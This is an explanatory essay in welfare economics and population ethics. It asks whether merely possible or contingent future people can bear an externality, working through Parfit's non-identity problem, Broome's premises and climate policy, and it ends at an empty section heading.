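# Can people who will never exist be victims of an externality?

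## What an externality is, and which people can bear one

An externality is an effect of someone's choice on other people that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. The usual example is pollution, as when smoke from a factory spoils the air for people nearby and the owner pays nothing for the damage. Economists treat externalities as a main reason markets fail, and their usual remedy is to make the chooser pay. The idea is easy to apply when the people who suffer are alive, but much harder when a choice determines whether people exist at all. Human extinction is the extreme case. It would kill everyone then living and prevent all later people from existing, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether the loss of those later lives harms anyone.

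In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, argued that extinction imposes a cost on the people it prevents from existing. Roughly 100 billion humans have lived so far, and trillions more might follow if humanity lasts. Leigh called extinction the ultimate market failure because most of the people with the biggest stake in preventing it do not exist yet. They cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue, or pay the living to protect them. But he said the externality arises only if one gives moral weight to the well-being of future generations. In the lecture, that means accepting the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it. Someone who rejects that view can agree that extinction would be terrible for the people it kills but deny that the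 generations who never exist are victims.

### A polluter and a neighbour

Suppose a factory owner can run a boiler for up to two hours a day, and each hour of smoke ruins $100 worth of a neighbour's laundry. The first hour is worth $150 to the owner and the second $60. If smoke costs the owner nothing, the owner runs the boiler for both hours, gaining $210 while the neighbour loses $200. That $200 is the external cost, the part of a choice's cost that falls on people other than the person choosing.

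The second hour is wasteful because it costs the neighbour $100 and gains the owner only $60. The neighbour could pay the owner $80 to give it up, and each would be $20 better off. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement: at least one person prefers the new state and nobody prefers the old one. A state is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* defines market failure as a market outcome that is not Pareto efficient.

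If the two cannot strike a bargain, a government can internalize the externality, which means making the owner pay a price equal to the external cost. At $100 per hour of smoke, the owner still runs the boiler for the first hour but gives up the second. The price has this effect even if the government keeps the money and the victim doesn't know about the damage. The price alone is not a Pareto improvement, however, because it cuts the owner's gain from $210 to $50. If the government returns the $100 of revenue to the owner as a fixed sum, and the neighbour adds $80, both again end up $20 better off. The government needs the $100 figure to set the price, and that figure comes from what a particular person loses.

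Economists usually trace the idea of an externality to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), though Medema (2020) disputes that an unbroken tradition runs from Pigou to the present. The smoky factory was already the standard example when Coase (1960) criticised the usual remedies in *The Problem of Social Cost*. Economists have not agreed on a definition. In 1969 Kenneth Arrow treated an externality as a missing market, where one agent's activity affects another's welfare and the effect has no price. Berta (2017) follows the development of this definition in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*. Other economists wanted to keep the word for unintended side effects.

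These quarrels are about which kinds of effect count, and all sides agree that the effect must fall on somebody. The definition in CORE Econ's textbook refers to an effect "on other people". Cornes and Sandler (1996) open their discussion in *Theory of externalities* with James Meade's 1973 definition, which refers to damage to persons "who were not fully consenting parties" to the decision. They note that his wording covers a very wide range of situations, including many that other economists would call something else. A person who is never conceived has certainly not consented to anything, but Meade's definition also requires damage to some person, and that requirement is the difficult one for people who will never exist.

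### People who do not exist yet

Textbook economics counts some people who are not yet born among those who can bear an externality. CORE Econ lists the overuse of antibiotics as an example. Overuse makes bacteria resistant, and future patients die of infections that doctors could once treat. Some of those patients may not be born for decades.

Whether a person can be a victim of an externality depends on how their existence is related to the choice that causes it. Living people exist now, and future people do not exist yet but will. Contingent people are those whose existence depends on the choice, and merely possible people could have existed but never do. These groups overlap. Suppose a couple is deciding whether to have a child, while the family next door will have a daughter next year whatever the couple does. The daughter is a future person but not a contingent one. The couple's own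 child is contingent, and is also either a future person or a merely possible one, depending on what they decide.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, gave a simple case of a victim like the daughter next door. He imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. As with the neighbour's laundry, the comparison is between two outcomes for the same person, who is worse off in one of them.

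Some people would still give the child little or no weight. One theory, which Parfit rejected, holds that morality covers only people who can harm and benefit each other, and a child a century away can do nothing to Parfit. A more common practice, especially in welfare economics, is to discount harms for each year of delay. At 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit found this indefensible, and compared the glass to an arrow shot into a distant wood. If the arrow wounds someone there, the distance is no excuse. Even an economist who keeps the discount rate has no reason to deny that there is a victim, since discounting reduces the weight of the child's injury but doesn't change who is injured.

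The second, larger case comes from Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, in which a Nuclear Technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people, none of whom existed when the technician skipped the check. Parfit assumed that the same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank, and that they would have escaped the catastrophe. So the technician saved a little effort, and the harm fell on other people.

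The example depends on that assumption. If the choice had also changed who was born, the victims would owe their existence to it, and it would no longer be clear that they were worse off (philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and greenhouse gas emissions are a real case of it). Even the technician's case may not avoid the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a delay of a split second before conception would very probably produce a different person, and over two hundred years an hour spent on a tank could lead to many such delays. Parfit's answer was that very many choices do affect who exists, but that morality can ignore these effects where nobody can predict them in particular. This seems right for someone deciding whether to check a tank, but it is less satisfying as an account of who ended up worse off. Still, if we grant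 that the same people exist either way, they can be victims even though they are not yet born.

This also means that Leigh's condition is stronger than cases like the technician's require. One can give future people full weight without accepting the total view, by counting harms to anyone who will exist regardless. The total view, or something like it, is needed to count the people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

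The philosopher W. V. Quine held that everybody who ever actually exists counts and merely possible people do not. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, found a problem with this view when choices come in sequence. Suppose Alice will exist whatever happens. The chooser can leave her alone with a well-being of 3, or can create Bob and then give Alice 2 and Bob 5, or Alice 4 and Bob 1. Once Bob exists he counts, so a chooser who maximizes total well-being would pick 2 for Alice and 5 for Bob. Foreseeing this, the chooser does not create Bob, since Alice would get 2 instead of 3. Bob is then merely possible, so only Alice's interests matter, yet she would have been better off if the chooser had created Bob and given her 4 and him 1.

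A defender of Quine could reply that the 4 was never available, given what the chooser would have done later. Gustafsson answers that telling the chooser to consider every plan that could be carried out does not solve the problem, because the rule then recommends creating Bob for Alice's sake and, once he exists, recommends the division that gives her 2. This does not mean that Bob bears an externality, but it does suggest that ignoring people like him consistently is harder than it looks.

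### Worse for someone, or just worse

On a person-affecting view, a choice is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, so we are not required to create happy people for their own sake. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in the slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. The total view is the standard example.

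Person-affecting views differ on whose well-being to count. Hilary Greaves's University of Oxford seminar notes, *Person-affecting theories, part I*, distinguish presentists, who count the people who exist now, actualists, who count everyone who ever actually exists, and necessitarians, who count the people who will exist whichever option the chooser takes. In the case of the child in the wood, a strict presentist cannot count the child's wound, while an actualist and a necessitarian both do.

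Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, illustrates the practical difference between person-affecting and impersonal views with an imagined donor who has $4,500. The donor could give the money to a malaria charity and save one child, who would live about 70 more good years. Or the donor could give it to a group that works against nuclear war, which would raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity does survive, the donor expects a hundred quadrillion good lives of about 70 years each. Multiplying the chance by the number of lives gives ten lives, or 700 years. An impersonal view that adds up expected years therefore favours the second gift by ten to one. On most person-affecting views, nearly all of those 700 years don't count, because they belong to people who might never exist. Thornley thinks person-affecting views are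 mistaken, but considers them the most natural way to resist the conclusion that the second gift is better.

Person-affecting views may owe part of their appeal to a weaker idea. Arrhenius (2003) points out in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* that "better for people" can mean simply that everything good is located in the lives of individuals, which the total view also accepts. The views disagree only if we add that one outcome cannot be better or worse than another unless it is better or worse for at least one individual. The ordinary notion of an external cost involves the same comparison, since damage to somebody means that this person would have been better off otherwise. An economist who speaks of externalities is therefore using a person-affecting idea, whatever their ethical views.

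### Three questions about each case

The same three questions apply whether the choice concerns a single child or the launch of a superintelligent AI.

The neighbour, the child in the wood and the technician's victims are all worse off. Whether a merely possible person is worse off depends on whether never existing can be worse for someone, which philosophers dispute.

*Could that person's interest enter a price or a test of efficiency?* The neighbour can offer the factory owner $80. The technician's victims can offer nothing, because they do not exist when the tank needs checking. But a regulator could estimate the damage and charge whoever runs the site, and the charge would work even if the victims received none of the money. The victims will also have preferences one day, so it makes sense to ask what they would prefer, even if the living have to guess. Merely possible people never have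 preferences or suffer damage, so an economist who wants to include them in the calculation has to find a number for them in some other way.

An impersonal view allows for a cost that leaves nobody worse off, while a person-affecting view does not. But a cost that falls on nobody is a strange kind of external cost. Someone could accept the total view, believe that the loss of all later generations would be the worst part of human extinction, and still refuse to call that loss an externality.

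## A child who is never conceived: can non-existence be worse for someone?

Suppose a couple could have a child who would live a long and happy life, but they decide not to, and nobody else gains or loses by the decision. If the decision has a victim, it is the child, a merely possible person who has missed a good life. So the decision has an external cost only if never existing can be worse for the child than existing.

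Narveson thought the question was confused. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) recount in *The Value of Existence*, he argued in 1967 that nobody becomes happier by being born, because there is no earlier, less happy state to compare with. His argument leaves open whether we can compare the child's life with the outcome in which the child never lives.

### Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999) that this comparison fails too. If living were better for a person than never living, then never living would have been worse for that person. But in that case "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, break the reasoning into premises, given here in slightly simpler form:

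1. If outcome A is better for a person than outcome B, then B is worse for that person than A.
2. If an outcome is better or worse for a person than another, it would still be so if it came about.
3. Nothing is better or worse for a person who never exists.

Suppose the happy life would be better for the child than never existing. By premise 1, never existing is worse for the child than the happy life. By premise 2, never existing would still be worse for the child if the couple had no child. But then the child never exists, and by premise 3 nothing is worse for the child. These last two claims contradict each other, so the happy life cannot be better for the child than never existing.

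If we swap "better" and "worse", the same steps show that a life of unrelieved pain cannot be worse for the person living it than never existing. Many philosophers find this conclusion much harder to accept, and courts have faced it in lawsuits over being born.

The argument is especially awkward for people with a person-affecting view. Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, asks us to choose between two futures of equal size, one full of people with excellent lives and the other full of different people with hellish lives. The choice makes no difference to anyone alive now. If Broome is right, the excellent future is not better for anybody, since each future person exists in only one of the two. Anyone with a person-affecting view must then deny that the excellent future is better. Most philosophers who accept Broome's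 conclusion, including Broome, avoid this by giving up the person-affecting view. Others look for a mistake in his premises.

For the unconceived child, however, premise 3 is enough by itself, because it rules out that never existing is worse for someone who never exists. A philosopher who gives up only premise 2 can say that life is better than never existing for the children who are born, but still has to agree that the childless couple left nobody worse off.

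### A well-being of zero

Melinda Roberts, a philosopher at the College of New Jersey, rejects premise 3. She gives the example of Nora, who has no properties in an outcome where she does not exist. Roberts takes this to mean that Nora's well-being in that outcome is zero. By this reasoning, if the couple's child would have had a lifetime well-being of 50, never existing leaves the child 50 worse off. An economist could use that number to set a price.

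The problem is how to justify assigning Nora zero well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the proposal contradicts itself, because having a well-being of zero is a property, and Nora is supposed to have no properties. Roberts has also argued that, just as she has zero money in China although she does not live there, she can have zero well-being in a world where she does not exist. Krister Bykvist answers this in *Person-affecting and non-identity*, in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 2*, edited by Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen (2020). Having zero money in China just means having no money there, but having no well-being is different from having neutral well-being. His socks and the number 2 have no well-being, but nobody would say that life is going neither well nor badly for them.

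Bykvist suspects that an ambiguity makes it seem natural to assign zero well-being to a child who never exists. There is more water in the ocean than in a desert that has none, and in the same sense there is more well-being for the child in the outcome where the child lives. It doesn't follow that the child would be better off there, since that requires the child to be doing less well in the other outcome, where there is no child. This seems right, and the distinction affects how we measure inequality. If people who are never conceived really had zero well-being, they would be worse off than almost everyone alive, and the world would contain far more inequality than anyone had recognized.

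Roberts does not conclude from the zero that childless couples do wrong. In a paper in the same collection, she imagines a woman deciding whether to take a fertility drug with mild side effects for the child. Without the drug, a particular child has a 0.0001 chance of being born, with a well-being of 10. With the drug, the chance is 0.0099 and the well-being 8. (Roberts notes that the real chances for any particular child would be far smaller.) If never existing counts as zero, the child's expected well-being is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 without the drug and 8 × 0.0099 = 0.0792 with it. Taking the drug is therefore permissible, even though it lowers the child's well-being if the child is born. But Roberts adds that a choice can be wrong only because of its effect on someone who does or will exist in the outcome that follows. The couple's unconceived child never exists, so even if the child has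 lost 50 units of well-being, the loss cannot make the couple's decision wrong under this principle.

### Better to exist, but not worse never to have existed

Nils Holtug, and Arrhenius with Rabinowicz, keep premise 3 and reject premise 2. Rabinowicz (2009) gave a short version of the reasoning in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*. "Better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person, and a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. States of affairs are abstract, so the state in which a certain woman never lives exists as a possibility even while she is alive. She exists too, so her life can be better for her than never having lived. If she had never lived, the two states would still have existed but she would not, so nothing would have been worse for her.

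The same is true of preferences, which makes the idea less strange. A woman who enjoys her life can prefer it to never having been born. She would have had no preferences if she had never been born, but that is no reason to doubt that she prefers being alive.

In an earlier paper, *Better to Be Than Not to Be?*, Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010) concede that their answer departs from ordinary usage. When we call one outcome better for someone, we usually also accept that the alternative would be worse for that person if it happened. They think this habit comes from cases in which the person exists either way, like the neighbour with the laundry. They also want to keep premise 1. Holtug had once suggested that existence could be better for a person even though non-existence was not worse, but they think this tampers with the meaning of the words. Holtug later moved to a position like theirs.

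Bykvist objects to this whole approach. We call sharpness good in a knife because a knife could be good by being sharp. Similarly, he argues, a state of affairs can have value for a person only if it could obtain and thereby make something good, bad or neutral for that person. A person's own non-existence can never do this, since the person is missing whenever it obtains, so it has no value for them and there is nothing to compare the life with. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could reply that Bykvist has the order backwards. On a view common among philosophers influenced by measurement theory, we begin with judgments that one thing is better than another and construct degrees of goodness from them, so a comparison does not need a degree of goodness on each side. Neither side has a conclusive argument, but the dispute affects only people who exist at some time.

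If the couple have the child, the child gains something, since living is better for the child than never having lived, but if they don't, nobody loses anything. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore can't identify a victim of the decision not to have the child. They can still hold that the outcome with the child is better, because it would be better for someone who would exist if it came about.

*On the value of coming into existence* (Holtug 2001) argues that failing to come into existence can, in an important sense, harm a person. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain this as "extrinsic" harm, which we do to someone by not creating them if existing would have been better for them. The couple's child would then count as harmed. But this kind of harm consists entirely of a missed benefit, and the person who missed it does not exist to be worse off. An economist could adopt this definition, but it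 is broader than the ordinary notion of damage to somebody.

### The guardian angel

Rabinowicz and Arrhenius offer a way to compare a life with never existing, even if never existing has no level of well-being. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about one person's interests. Between two lives for that person, the angel picks the one with more well-being. She picks no life over a miserable life, and a happy life over no life. On their account, one outcome is better for a person than another if the angel would choose it for that person's sake. They also offer a version without angels, in which A is better for someone than B if and only if one ought to prefer A to B for that person's sake.

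If "for that person's sake" means "caring only about what is better for that person", the definition is circular, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that they may have to accept this. If it means something else, what we ought to prefer for someone's sake may not be better for them. In one of Bykvist's examples, a demon will kill you unless you eat disgusting mud. We ought to prefer, for your sake, that you eat it, but eating mud is not in itself better for you.

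Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raise a different problem. While the couple are still deciding, the angel would choose a happy life for the child, so existing would be better for the child and never existing would be worse. Suppose the couple then decide, irrevocably, against having the child. The child will now never exist, and according to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz nothing is worse for someone who never exists. So it is no longer true that never existing is worse for the child, merely because the couple made up their minds. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find this very implausible, and they think Holtug faces the same difficulty.

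Arrhenius and Rabinowicz replied that their original wording had led to a misinterpretation. In the new wording, the angel compares her charge's existence with non-existence and prefers one of them, instead of choosing whether to bring her charge into existence. On a natural reading, this stops the verdict from changing over time. If the couple never have the child, never existing was not worse for the child at any point, including while the couple were deciding.

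But the couple may want to know before they decide whether existing would be better for the child, and on this view the answer depends on what they decide. There is also a problem with the definition. If the couple ought to prefer the happy life for the child's sake, then by the definition that life is better for the child than never existing, even if they remain childless, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz deny. They could reply that someone who never exists has no sake for anyone to act on, but then the unconceived child has no guardian angel either.

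### Nelson's unborn son

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve avoid these difficulties by accepting that the unconceived child can lose out. Their example is Admiral Nelson, who died at Trafalgar and so had no further children with Emma Hamilton. We can describe a son they might have had and imagine the great life he would have led. They think it makes sense to say that never being born is worse for this son, just as it makes sense to say that never marrying was worse for Pope Francis, if he would have had a good marriage. They replace premise 3 with a weaker one, that nothing is better or worse for a person who exists in none of the outcomes under consideration, actual or imagined. Nelson's son and the couple's child each exist in one of those outcomes, so the weaker premise doesn't apply to them.

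They claim that some level of well-being within a life is equivalent, for the person living it, to never existing, but unlike Roberts, they do not give the unborn any level of well-being. If the equivalent level is 0 and the child's would have been 50, never existing is worse for the child. Bykvist doubts that they can avoid giving the unborn a level of well-being. Someone exactly as tall as a person who measures 170 centimetres also measures 170 centimetres. Likewise, if never existing is exactly as good for the child as a life at 0, the child who never exists seems to have a well-being of 0 as well, which brings back Roberts's problem.

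The comparison with the pope is also weaker than it looks. Francis existed whether or not he married, so his life could lack a marriage, but Nelson's son has no life that could lack anything. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that "person", in ordinary use, can refer not only to flesh-and-blood individuals but also to someone we describe across several possible outcomes, and that for comparing outcomes it does not matter if this someone is purely fictional. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that an abstract object is not a person, because it has no body, cannot be happy or sad and cannot make decisions. Even if we accept the wider usage, it is doubtful that such a "person" can be a victim, since a reader can think that a novel's ending is worse for the heroine without supposing that anybody has suffered a loss.

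Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, suggest another way to make the comparison without requiring the person to exist. They treat "better for" as a relation between possible lives (ways things might go for someone), not one that includes the person. They also argue that the crucial premise of the metaphysical case against comparing existence with non-existence would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone. Their analysis removes one reason for denying that never existing can be worse for someone, but leaves open whether it is, including in the couple's case.

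Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raise a further difficulty for their own view. Suppose Fiona and Georgina are both alive and ill, and only one can be treated. Fiona would have a lifetime well-being of 70 with the treatment, Georgina would have 69, and whoever goes without would have 0. Fairness seems to require giving each an equal chance. Now suppose that neither exists, and that we can create either Fiona with 70 or Georgina with 69. If never existing is a loss like any other, fairness should again require equal chances, but hardly anyone would think it unfair to Georgina to create Fiona for certain. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that a benefit to a contingent person may not have the same moral force as a benefit to someone who exists anyway, though they say they cannot explain why. If they are right, we should not convert the child's 50 units directly into a price, as we would the neighbour's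 laundry bill.

In *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), Ingmar Persson argues that there are merely possible beings, who never exist, and that never existing is worse for them than a good life. His reasoning is that nothing is good or bad in itself for a being who has never existed, and that this is worse for the being than having a life in which things are good overall. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Bykvist and Campbell (2020) find the argument invalid as it stands, because it moves from comparing facts about value to comparing existence with non-existence. They repair it so that the conclusion follows, but reject both of the repaired premises.

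The argument that never existing can be worse for a child relies on the premise that anything neither good nor bad for a being is worse for it than something good. Bykvist and Campbell reply that a thing can be neither heavy nor light because its weight is in between, or because it has no weight. We can compare its weight with that of other things only in the first case. Similarly, never existing might be neither good nor bad for the child because it has no value for the child, and then we could not rank it below a good life.

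The other premise is that there are merely possible beings for whom non-existence is neutral. Persson infers that there are such beings from the fact that new beings could begin to exist. But the pope could have two children, and it does not follow that there are two merely possible children of the pope. Even if there were, it is unclear how they would be related to actual people. Bykvist and Campbell consider Tommy, a child who lived an utterly miserable life, and ask whether some merely possible being would have been Tommy if he had never been born. If so, something with no location and no power to affect anything could have been a living child, which is hard to believe. If not, what is better or worse for that being has no bearing on what is better or worse for Tommy.

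Persson also compares a child who is never conceived to an infant who lacks the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. He says that nothing is good or bad for this infant, yet its condition is worse for it than a good conscious life would be. But the infant is a living animal, whereas a child who is never conceived does not exist at all. And if each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness, a new brain would not benefit the infant, because it would bring someone else into existence.

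### Good for someone, but not better than nothing

Bykvist accepts Broome's three premises and their conclusion, but still thinks that a life can be good for the person who lives it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, Bykvist (2007) defines a good life by comparing it only with another life, not with non-existence. A person's life is neutral at a given time if going on in the same way would be exactly as good for that person as its ending then. A good life is better for the person who lives it than a life that is neutral in this sense from start to finish, and a bad life is worse.

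Persson doubts that such a good can give anyone a reason to create a child. Suppose we can either create Anna with a good life or help Ben, who already exists. If we help Ben, Anna never exists and so does not count. The reason to create her seems to disappear as soon as we fail to act on it. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the reason to create Anna is that someone would have a good life if we did. That is true whatever we do, so the reason does not depend on Anna's existing.

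This position seems to need the fewest assumptions. The couple can count the child's happiness as a reason to have the child without assuming that there are beings who never exist, or that such beings have a well-being of zero. Whether adding a happy person makes the world better or is neutral is a further question. But on this view, a decision not to have the child has no victim, because nobody exists who lacks the life that would have been good for the child. Bykvist contrasts parents who let an existing child die with parents who do not conceive a new one, and says that only the first choice leaves someone worse off.

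Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2020) explores a view on which a bad life is worse for a person than not existing, but a good life is neither better nor worse than not existing, nor equally good. This fits the common conviction that a life of agony is worse than no life, and it still implies that the happy child the couple never conceived has lost nothing.

### Which child?

All these positions refer to "the child", as though the couple had turned away one particular person. Roberts points out that a single ejaculate may contain 200 million or more sperm cells, and a different sperm would have produced a different child. Before the couple choose, they cannot identify any of these possible children. They can still make general judgments that help them decide, such as that any child they had would probably be happy, but these judgments don't identify anyone who goes without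 a life.

Bykvist considers the description "the person who would have been conceived" if a certain couple had had intercourse at a certain moment. This may pick out one possible person, if there is a fact about which sperm would have reached the egg. But when a couple never have children, no such moment is specified, so "the child they would have had" could fit an enormous number of possible people. The same problem arises for Nelson's son. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve require a description that identifies him uniquely, and his great life and famous parents would not do so.

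The couple could never have had more than a tiny fraction of their possible children. If every possible child counts as a victim because each loses by not existing, then a couple who do have a baby also leave at least 199,999,999 others worse off, and parents and non-parents impose almost the same external cost. A frozen embryo would narrow the choice to a particular child, but the embryo already exists and could develop into a person, which is why Bykvist distinguishes such potential persons from merely possible ones.

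The table sets aside this difficulty and assumes that a description has picked out one happy child whom the couple could have had.

| Position | Premise rejected | Is never existing worse for the unconceived child? | Could the child be the victim of an externality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | None | No | No |
| Roberts | 3: nothing is better or worse for someone who never exists | Yes, because the child has a well-being of zero | Yes, but the loss does not make the decision wrong |
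| Holtug | 2: what is better or worse for someone would still be so if it came about | No | Only if a missed benefit counts as harm |
| Arrhenius and Rabinowicz | 2 | No, although living would be better for the child if born | No |
| Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve | 3, which they weaken | Yes, although the child has no level of well-being | Yes, perhaps with a weaker claim than an existing person |
| Persson | 3 | Yes | Yes, if there are merely possible beings |
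| Bykvist | None | No, although the life would have been good for the child | No |

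## Greenhouse gas emissions that change who is born

A tax on carbon changes where people work, how they travel and whom they meet, so it also changes which children they have. Much of the damage from burning coal and oil will fall on people born long afterwards, most of whom would never have existed if earlier generations had emitted less. Unlike the couple's unconceived child, these people will exist and suffer, yet it is hard to say that the emissions make them worse off. This difficulty, called the non-identity problem, complicates what looks like an ordinary externality.

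### Depletion and conservation

Parfit based the problem on the fact that if your parents had waited a month longer to conceive, their child would have been somebody else. A policy that alters living standards also alters who marries whom and when couples conceive, so the share of people who would not have been born without it grows over time. Parfit thought it plausible that after one or two centuries this would be true of everybody in the community. He asked how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

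He then imagined a community that can either deplete its resources or conserve them. If it depletes them, life will be slightly better than under conservation for two centuries, then much worse for many centuries. The people of those later centuries will still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. A life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing, whether or not creating a person can benefit them. So depletion is not worse for anyone who ever lives.

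Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, gave a climate version of the non-identity problem. A community chooses a cheap energy policy over an expensive one, and the extra warming causes floods, droughts and hurricanes that kill many people in later centuries. Even the people killed are not worse off, because under the expensive policy they would never have existed. Other people would have lived instead, and lived much better. Only those merely possible people could be the victims, and counting them as victims requires one of the disputed views on which never existing can be worse for someone.

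Another suggestion is that the policy violates the rights of the people who suffer under it. Parfit answered with the story of a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. If he had a right to a better start in life, he could waive it. Parfit admitted that not everyone would waive it, so some objection based on rights remains. Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, doubts that such rights exist. If we cut emissions out of respect for a future person's right to a stable climate, that person is never born and so never has the right.

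Parfit thought the lack of a victim made no moral difference. He compared two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying. The other would find women with a temporary condition that has the same effect and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Either programme would let 1,000 couples a year have a healthy child instead of a disabled one. Cancelling the treatment would leave 1,000 particular children a year worse off than they could have been, while cancelling the advice would leave no child worse off, because women who waited would have had different children. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

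Parfit once expected most people to agree, but in 2017 he acknowledged that many did not. Some think we have weaker reasons to avoid bad effects on future people when those people would not exist without the choice that causes the effects. An economist who accepted this would have to put a lower price on the same flood if the emissions that caused it had also led to its victims being born.

### Four lessons about externalities

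Broome, in *Efficiency and future generations* (2018), asks what the non-identity problem does to welfare economics. He sets out four lessons that economics teaches about externalities:

1. Except in unusual circumstances, an economy with an externality is inefficient, so a Pareto improvement is possible.
2. Some Pareto improvement leads to a state that is itself efficient, so removing the whole inefficiency need not require a sacrifice from anyone.
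3. If those who cause the externality pay a price equal to the external cost, the inefficiency disappears, even if the victims receive none of the money.
4. If suitable payments between people accompany the price, the result is both efficient and a Pareto improvement on the original state.

A "state" here means the whole history of the world, past, present and future. The factory is one of the unusual cases where an externality doesn't cause inefficiency. The owner gains more from the boiler's first hour than the neighbour loses, so once the boiler no longer runs for a second hour, no deal can improve matters, although the neighbour still bears an external cost. In *Appendix to 'Efficiency and future generations'*, Broome gives the same kind of exception and says he knows of no general theorem that an externality causes inefficiency.

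All four lessons assume that the same people exist whatever happens. The first lesson requires an alternative that somebody prefers and nobody disprefers. We usually find one by having the people who gain pay the people who lose, so both groups have to exist in the alternative. Broome proves the second lesson by adding up everybody's utility in each possible state that nobody disprefers to the original, then picking the state with the highest total. If different people existed in different states, the highest total might belong to a state that did nothing for the people in the original one.

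In the third lesson, the price is the sum of what each affected person would pay for slightly lower emissions. If charging that price changes who is born, it is unclear whose payments to count. In the fourth lesson, compensation must leave no one preferring the original state, but it is disputed whether we can compare the two states for someone who exists in only one of them.

### How later people can pay earlier ones

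The passage of time is a separate obstacle, and Broome thinks economics can deal with it. Suppose Paula is old when her generation cuts its emissions, and Rosa, who will benefit, is born after Paula dies. Rosa can't compensate Paula directly, but Quentin, who is young now, can give Paula more goods in her old age, and Rosa can give goods to him when he is old. We can extend this chain across centuries by adding more people in between. Without such overlapping lives, Broome notes, an externality between generations would not cause Pareto inefficiency, because nobody could compensate the people who make sacrifices to prevent it.

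The living could also compensate themselves. If they invested less in roads and factories and more in windmills and insulation, they could consume as much as before, and their successors would inherit fewer roads and factories but a less polluted atmosphere, a mix they would prefer. Broome and the economist Duncan Foley therefore argue that the world could correct the inefficiency of climate change without anyone making a sacrifice. Broome claims only that self-interested people might agree to this, not that it would be the best or fairest response.

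Lawlor objects that the argument depends on several questionable assumptions, and that relying on it could harm both present and future generations. *Pareto Improving Climate Policies* supports Broome's distinction between the best policy and one that requires no sacrifice. In its global model with separate regions, the policy that maximizes social welfare is efficient but not necessarily a Pareto improvement.

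Rosa can repay Quentin only if she is born, however, and the new investments might prevent that.

### Comparing states with different people in them

One state Pareto dominates another if moving to it would be a Pareto improvement. When the population varies, we have to decide whose preferences to count, and Broome distinguishes three possibilities:

- A dominates B *from above* if at least one person who exists in A prefers A to B, and nobody who exists in A prefers B.
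- A dominates B *from below* if at least one person who exists in B prefers A to B, and nobody who exists in B prefers B.
- A *narrowly* dominates B if at least one person who exists in both prefers A to B, and nobody who exists in both prefers B.

Under each version of dominance, a state is efficient if no possible state dominates it. A version is useful only if two states can never dominate each other and no chain of dominance can lead back to the state it started from. Dominance from above fails this requirement. If A and B have nobody in common, and everybody prefers the state they live in to the one in which they never exist, then each state dominates the other.

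Narrow dominance avoids that problem, but its rankings can be cyclic. In Broome's example, three possible people, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, can each live a life of sort *e* or sort *f*, and each prefers *f*. The symbol Ω means that the person does not exist.

| State | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (e, f, Ω) | e | f | Ω |
| (Ω, e, f) | Ω | e | f |
| (f, Ω, e) | f | Ω | e |

Only Ben exists in both (e, f, Ω) and (Ω, e, f), and he is better off in (e, f, Ω), so (e, f, Ω) narrowly dominates (Ω, e, f). Only Cal exists in both (Ω, e, f) and (f, Ω, e), and Cal is better off in (Ω, e, f), so (Ω, e, f) narrowly dominates (f, Ω, e). But only Ann exists in both (f, Ω, e) and (e, f, Ω), and she is better off in (f, Ω, e), so (f, Ω, e) narrowly dominates (e, f, Ω). If these are the only possible states, none of them is efficient, and a government that kept making improvements would cycle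 through them forever. Broome notes that A-efficiency, which some economists use when family size varies, corresponds to narrow dominance and can also be cyclic.

Dominance from below may be more promising. People tend to adapt to their circumstances, and so to favour the state they are in. If they do, two states cannot dominate each other from below, because that would require everyone in A who has a preference to favour B, and everyone in B who has one to favour A. Broome does not know how to show that adaptation also prevents circles, and he thinks it would be a pity if the concept of efficiency depended on a quirk of human psychology.

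### Why an externality need not be inefficient

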